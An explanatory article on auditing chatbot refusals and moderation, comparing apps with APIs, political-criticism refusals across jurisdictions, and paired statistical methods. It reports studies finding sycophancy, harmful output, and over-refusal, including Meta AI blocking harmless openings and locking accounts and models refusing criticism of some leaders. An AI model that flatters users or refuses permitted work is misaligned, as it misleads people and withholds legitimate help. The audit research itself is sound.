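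Repeating such a test after each release need not be expensive. The API calls for the full audit, including the judges, cost about $42.

### Apps and APIs

The same audit shows how hard it is to separate an app from the model behind it. In ChatGPT's app, the researchers' free account got GPT-5.3-mini, a smaller model, 93% of the time and the flagship GPT-5.5 the other 7%, and the model sometimes changed partway through a conversation. The API test used GPT-5.3-chat. Gemini's app also alternated between two models. The researchers accessed the APIs through OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, and its version of a service may differ from the developer's own.

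Comparing one company's app with another's API can exaggerate the difference between the companies. In a policy memo about the audit, Steel and colleagues describe a "fortyfold gap between products". That figure matches the rate of harmful content from Gemini's app (40 of 60 runs) divided by the rate from Claude's API (one of 60). Claude's app produced harmful content in about four of 60 runs, so the gap between the two apps was about tenfold. The fortyfold ratio also depends on a single harmful run through Claude's API, and a second would have reduced it to twentyfold.

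Meta AI's app had the lowest rate of the four, at 5%, but it blocked 87% of the conversations, often at a harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. The audit did not measure how often the products refused harmless requests, so it can't show how much of Meta AI's low rate came from over-refusal.

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared moderation in apps and APIs more directly. During one week in October 2025, the researchers sent 100 sensitive questions and statements once each to the apps and APIs of ChatGPT and Gemini. GPT-4o judged that 18% of replies from both apps showed moderation, compared with 13% from ChatGPT's API and 9% from Gemini's.

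The two percentages alone don't show whether chance could explain the nine-point gap between Gemini's app and API, because that depends on which prompts each one moderated. If the app moderated the same nine prompts as the API plus nine others, all nine disagreements went in the same direction, which would happen by chance 0.4% of the time. If the app and the API moderated entirely different prompts, the disagreements split 18 to 9, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time.

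The judging is a bigger weakness, because GPT-4o's verdicts on moderation agreed with the researchers' own only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 for Gemini and 0.15 for ChatGPT. A separate classifier, which labeled each reply individually, found moderation in 82% of app replies and 58% of API replies. Both methods showed heavier moderation in the apps, but their results differ too much to establish how common moderation was.

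Studies of other behavior find gaps in both directions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) examined four models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and found it more common in the app for three of them. DeepSeek showed a large gap in the opposite direction on one measure, moral sycophancy.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine sets of questions. Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API, but the gap varied widely. It was 19 points for GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

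| Product | Measure | App | API | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Harmful output | 38% | 62% | Steel and colleagues |
| Gemini | Harmful output | 67% | 62% | Steel and colleagues |
| Claude | Harmful output | About 7% | 2% | Steel and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | Moderated replies | 18% | 13% | Lipphardt and colleagues |
| Gemini | Moderated replies | 18% | 9% | Lipphardt and colleagues |
| DeepSeek | Moral sycophancy | 43.0% | 82.3% | *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* |
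| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Correct answers on WinoGrande | 75.0% | 94.0% | *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* |

No standard correction converts an API refusal rate into an app refusal rate, and the gap between them can change over time, even for a single model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In a later round, it still scored about 75 through the API, but many of its web answers scored zero. Companies sometimes add a safeguard to only one interface. AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation* found that Google had put election safeguards in Gemini's web version but not in its API.

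The choice of interface can reverse a ranking. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). Apps were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question gave one right and one wrong answer 5.2% of the time in the app, compared with 3.1% through the API. Repeating prompts through an API may therefore understate how much an app's answers vary.

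Adding approximate copies of the apps' system prompts to the API requests reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, and changing the temperature made no significant difference to accuracy. These results concern accuracy, not refusals, but an auditor has no reason to expect refusals to be easier to reproduce, since filters found only in the app could affect them directly.

### Ten models and political criticism

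The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares models only through their APIs. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten text models from six companies for political material about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. Five of the jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, and five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) do not. When asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones.

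The Board ran the tests in March 2026 through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, from an internet address in Australia. It repeated each prompt five times at temperature 1.0. The full design, which included requests for opinions and for violent material, called for 14,000 responses. The Board received 13,524 and attributes the missing 476 to technical failures. It labeled the responses with automated classifiers that matched human labels 97% of the time on a separate sample. Correcting for the errors in that sample would change the two refusal rates only slightly, to about 12% and 33%.

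Across five repeats of each request, refusal rates differed between leaders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticizing Xi Jinping and none of the five about Donald Trump. If both requests had the same refusal rate, a split that extreme would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The model refused four of five requests about Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, and two of five about Shigeru Ishiba, a former prime minister of Japan, a difference that chance could easily explain.

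To test the overall gap, the Board used a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the effect of the legal context while allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + b × restrictive + model effect + jurisdiction effect + target effect

Here p is the probability of a refusal, and "restrictive" is 1 for the five restrictive jurisdictions and 0 for the others. The estimate of b was 2.16, which multiplies the odds of refusal by 8.6 (95% interval 2.75 to 27). The odds calculated from the overall percentages, 14% and 34%, differ by a factor of only 3.2. The fitted figure is larger because it compares requests to the same model about similar targets, while the overall percentages combine models that almost never refuse with models that often do. The interval is wide mainly because there were only ten jurisdictions, and repeating each prompt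 more times would not have narrowed it much.

The formula also wrongly assumes that the legal context affects every model equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 59% of those about restrictive ones. GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none of either. The average gap is therefore a poor estimate of the gap for any particular model, and a different selection of ten models could have produced a much larger or smaller average gap.

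Model names also need checking. The Board refers to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "Claude Sonnet 4", the name of an earlier model, although it lists the exact version elsewhere. It also writes that Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for critical material, but one of its tables shows a 25% refusal rate for that model on Taiwan. The table probably has the names of the Gemini and DeepSeek models swapped, because switching them makes its averages match the text.

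The study provides no direct evidence about consumer apps, and the Board says it was not designed to simulate them. The Board switched off the cloud services' content filters and told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly. ChatGPT or Gemini, with their own instructions and filters, might refuse more or fewer of these requests. The gap between jurisdictions may well appear in the apps too, since they run on related models, but checking this would require sending the same prompts through the apps.

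### Location and language

The Board used a single Australian address, so its study can't show whether someone in Thailand would get more refusals. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, tested the effect of location by sending 1,118 sensitive queries to 15 models through connections in 12 countries, in 13 languages, and collected more than 700,000 replies. For German political statements sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate of moderated replies was about 74% higher from India than from Brazil, and 45% higher than from Germany.

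These are relative differences, which can sound larger than they are. A rise from 5% to 8.7% is a 74% increase, and so is a rise from 40% to about 70%. An audit that compares locations should give both rates as well as the ratio.

Language can matter at least as much. In the same study, evasive or partial answers made up 14.3% of replies in German and 24.9% in Zulu. AI Forensics found that Microsoft's Copilot moderated 90% of prompts about the EU elections in English but only 28% in German. An auditor who compares an English speaker in the US with a German speaker in Germany can't tell whether language or location caused a gap. Sending prompts in both languages from both countries makes it possible to separate the two effects.

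### Matching the conditions

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* offers a good model for comparing apps and APIs fairly. For each question, the researchers opened a new chat in every app, prepared the matching API requests, and once everything was ready, submitted them all within seconds of one another. They ran each question five times across several accounts. Before scoring, they removed the formatting from the apps' replies so that the same scoring process received plain text from both sources.

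A refusal audit of two image products can interleave its trials in a similar way. The auditor sends the first prompt to both products within a few minutes, in random order, and then moves on to the next. If the auditor tested one product in the first week and the other in the second, a change between the weeks would look like a difference between the products.

Dates are harder to interleave, because an auditor can't return to last month's ChatGPT. Some APIs keep older dated versions available for a while, so the auditor can test the old and new models side by side. For an app, the best substitute is to test on a regular schedule, with several rounds before and after any suspected change. The auditor can also include an open model that runs on their own computer. If its measured refusal rate changes although the model has not, something in the audit caused the change, perhaps the judge. To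 avoid inconsistent judging, the auditor can save every response and have one judge label them all at the end, in mixed order and without the product names or dates.

A log of model versions and dates is especially useful for comparisons over time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) publishes one on a website, with the date, the model and the exact version of the Wikipedia page that the researchers used as a prompt for each entry. Their tests of OpenAI's chat model used GPT-4.1 in July 2025 and GPT-5 from August, so readers can see that a shift between those months may come from the new model. A version name still needs a date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that even a named model is "a moving target", because many updates happen silently.

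### Comparing prompt by prompt

When two systems receive the same prompts, the auditor should analyze the results in pairs. Suppose systems A and B each receive the same 200 prompts once.

| | B accepts | B does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 120 | 20 |
| A does not deliver | 4 | 56 |

A accepts 70% of the prompts and B accepts 62%. If the auditor treats these as two unrelated samples, the 95% interval for the eight-point difference runs from −1 to 17 points, so chance could explain it. But the systems agree on 176 of the prompts, and only the other 24 reveal anything about which system is stricter. With r prompts that only A accepted, s that only B accepted and n prompts in total, the standard error of the difference is

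√(r + s − (r − s)²/n) / n

For this audit, the paired standard error is 2.4 points, about half the unpaired figure, and the interval narrows to between 3 and 13 points. Pairing helps most when the same prompts tend to be difficult for both systems, and less when each system's answers are largely random, because the two sets of results are then only weakly correlated.

With several repeats per prompt, the clustered bootstrap can do the same job. Each time the computer draws a prompt, it includes every result from both systems. It then calculates the difference between the systems' rates instead of a single average rate. Closely related prompts should also be drawn together. The 400 election prompts came from 200 headlines, 54 of which were existing headlines with another politician's name put in, so a headline and all its variants should count as one unit.

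Totals can hide large changes even when the test is fair. Suppose an auditor sends each of six image requests ten times to the old version of a chatbot and ten times to the new one.

| Request | Accepted by old version | Accepted by new version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hijab | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | −6 |
| Remove a turban | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | −6 |
| Remove a nun's habit | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −3 |
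| Portrait of a person with severe acne | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | +6 |
| Politician giving a speech | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | +5 |
| Woman in a swimsuit | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | +4 |
| Total | 30 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 0 |

The updated version is much stricter about religious dress and more lenient about the other three requests. Both versions accept 50% of requests overall, so the totals alone don't show these changes.

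The right interval depends on the claim. Treating all the trials as independent puts the change in the acceptance rate between −18 and +18 points. Resampling whole requests widens the range to about −40 to +40, because another six requests might have included more whose acceptance rate fell or more whose acceptance rate rose. Six requests are far too few to estimate the average change for image requests in general.

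The results are enough to show that the chatbot's treatment of these particular requests changed. The auditor can test this by randomly shuffling each request's 20 results between the old and new versions, recalculating the six changes, squaring them and adding them up. The real changes give a total of 158. Totals from shuffled results average about 30 and would reach 158 less than once in a thousand tries.

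An auditor with a longer list should be careful about singling out the prompts that changed most. Suppose 200 prompts each have a 50% chance of acceptance and the update has no effect. With ten trials per version, about two prompts would still gain or lose six or more acceptances by chance. Before reporting that a company has changed its treatment of a particular request, the auditor should run that prompt again on both versions, or on the new one alone if the old one is unavailable, and use only the new trials to estimate the change.
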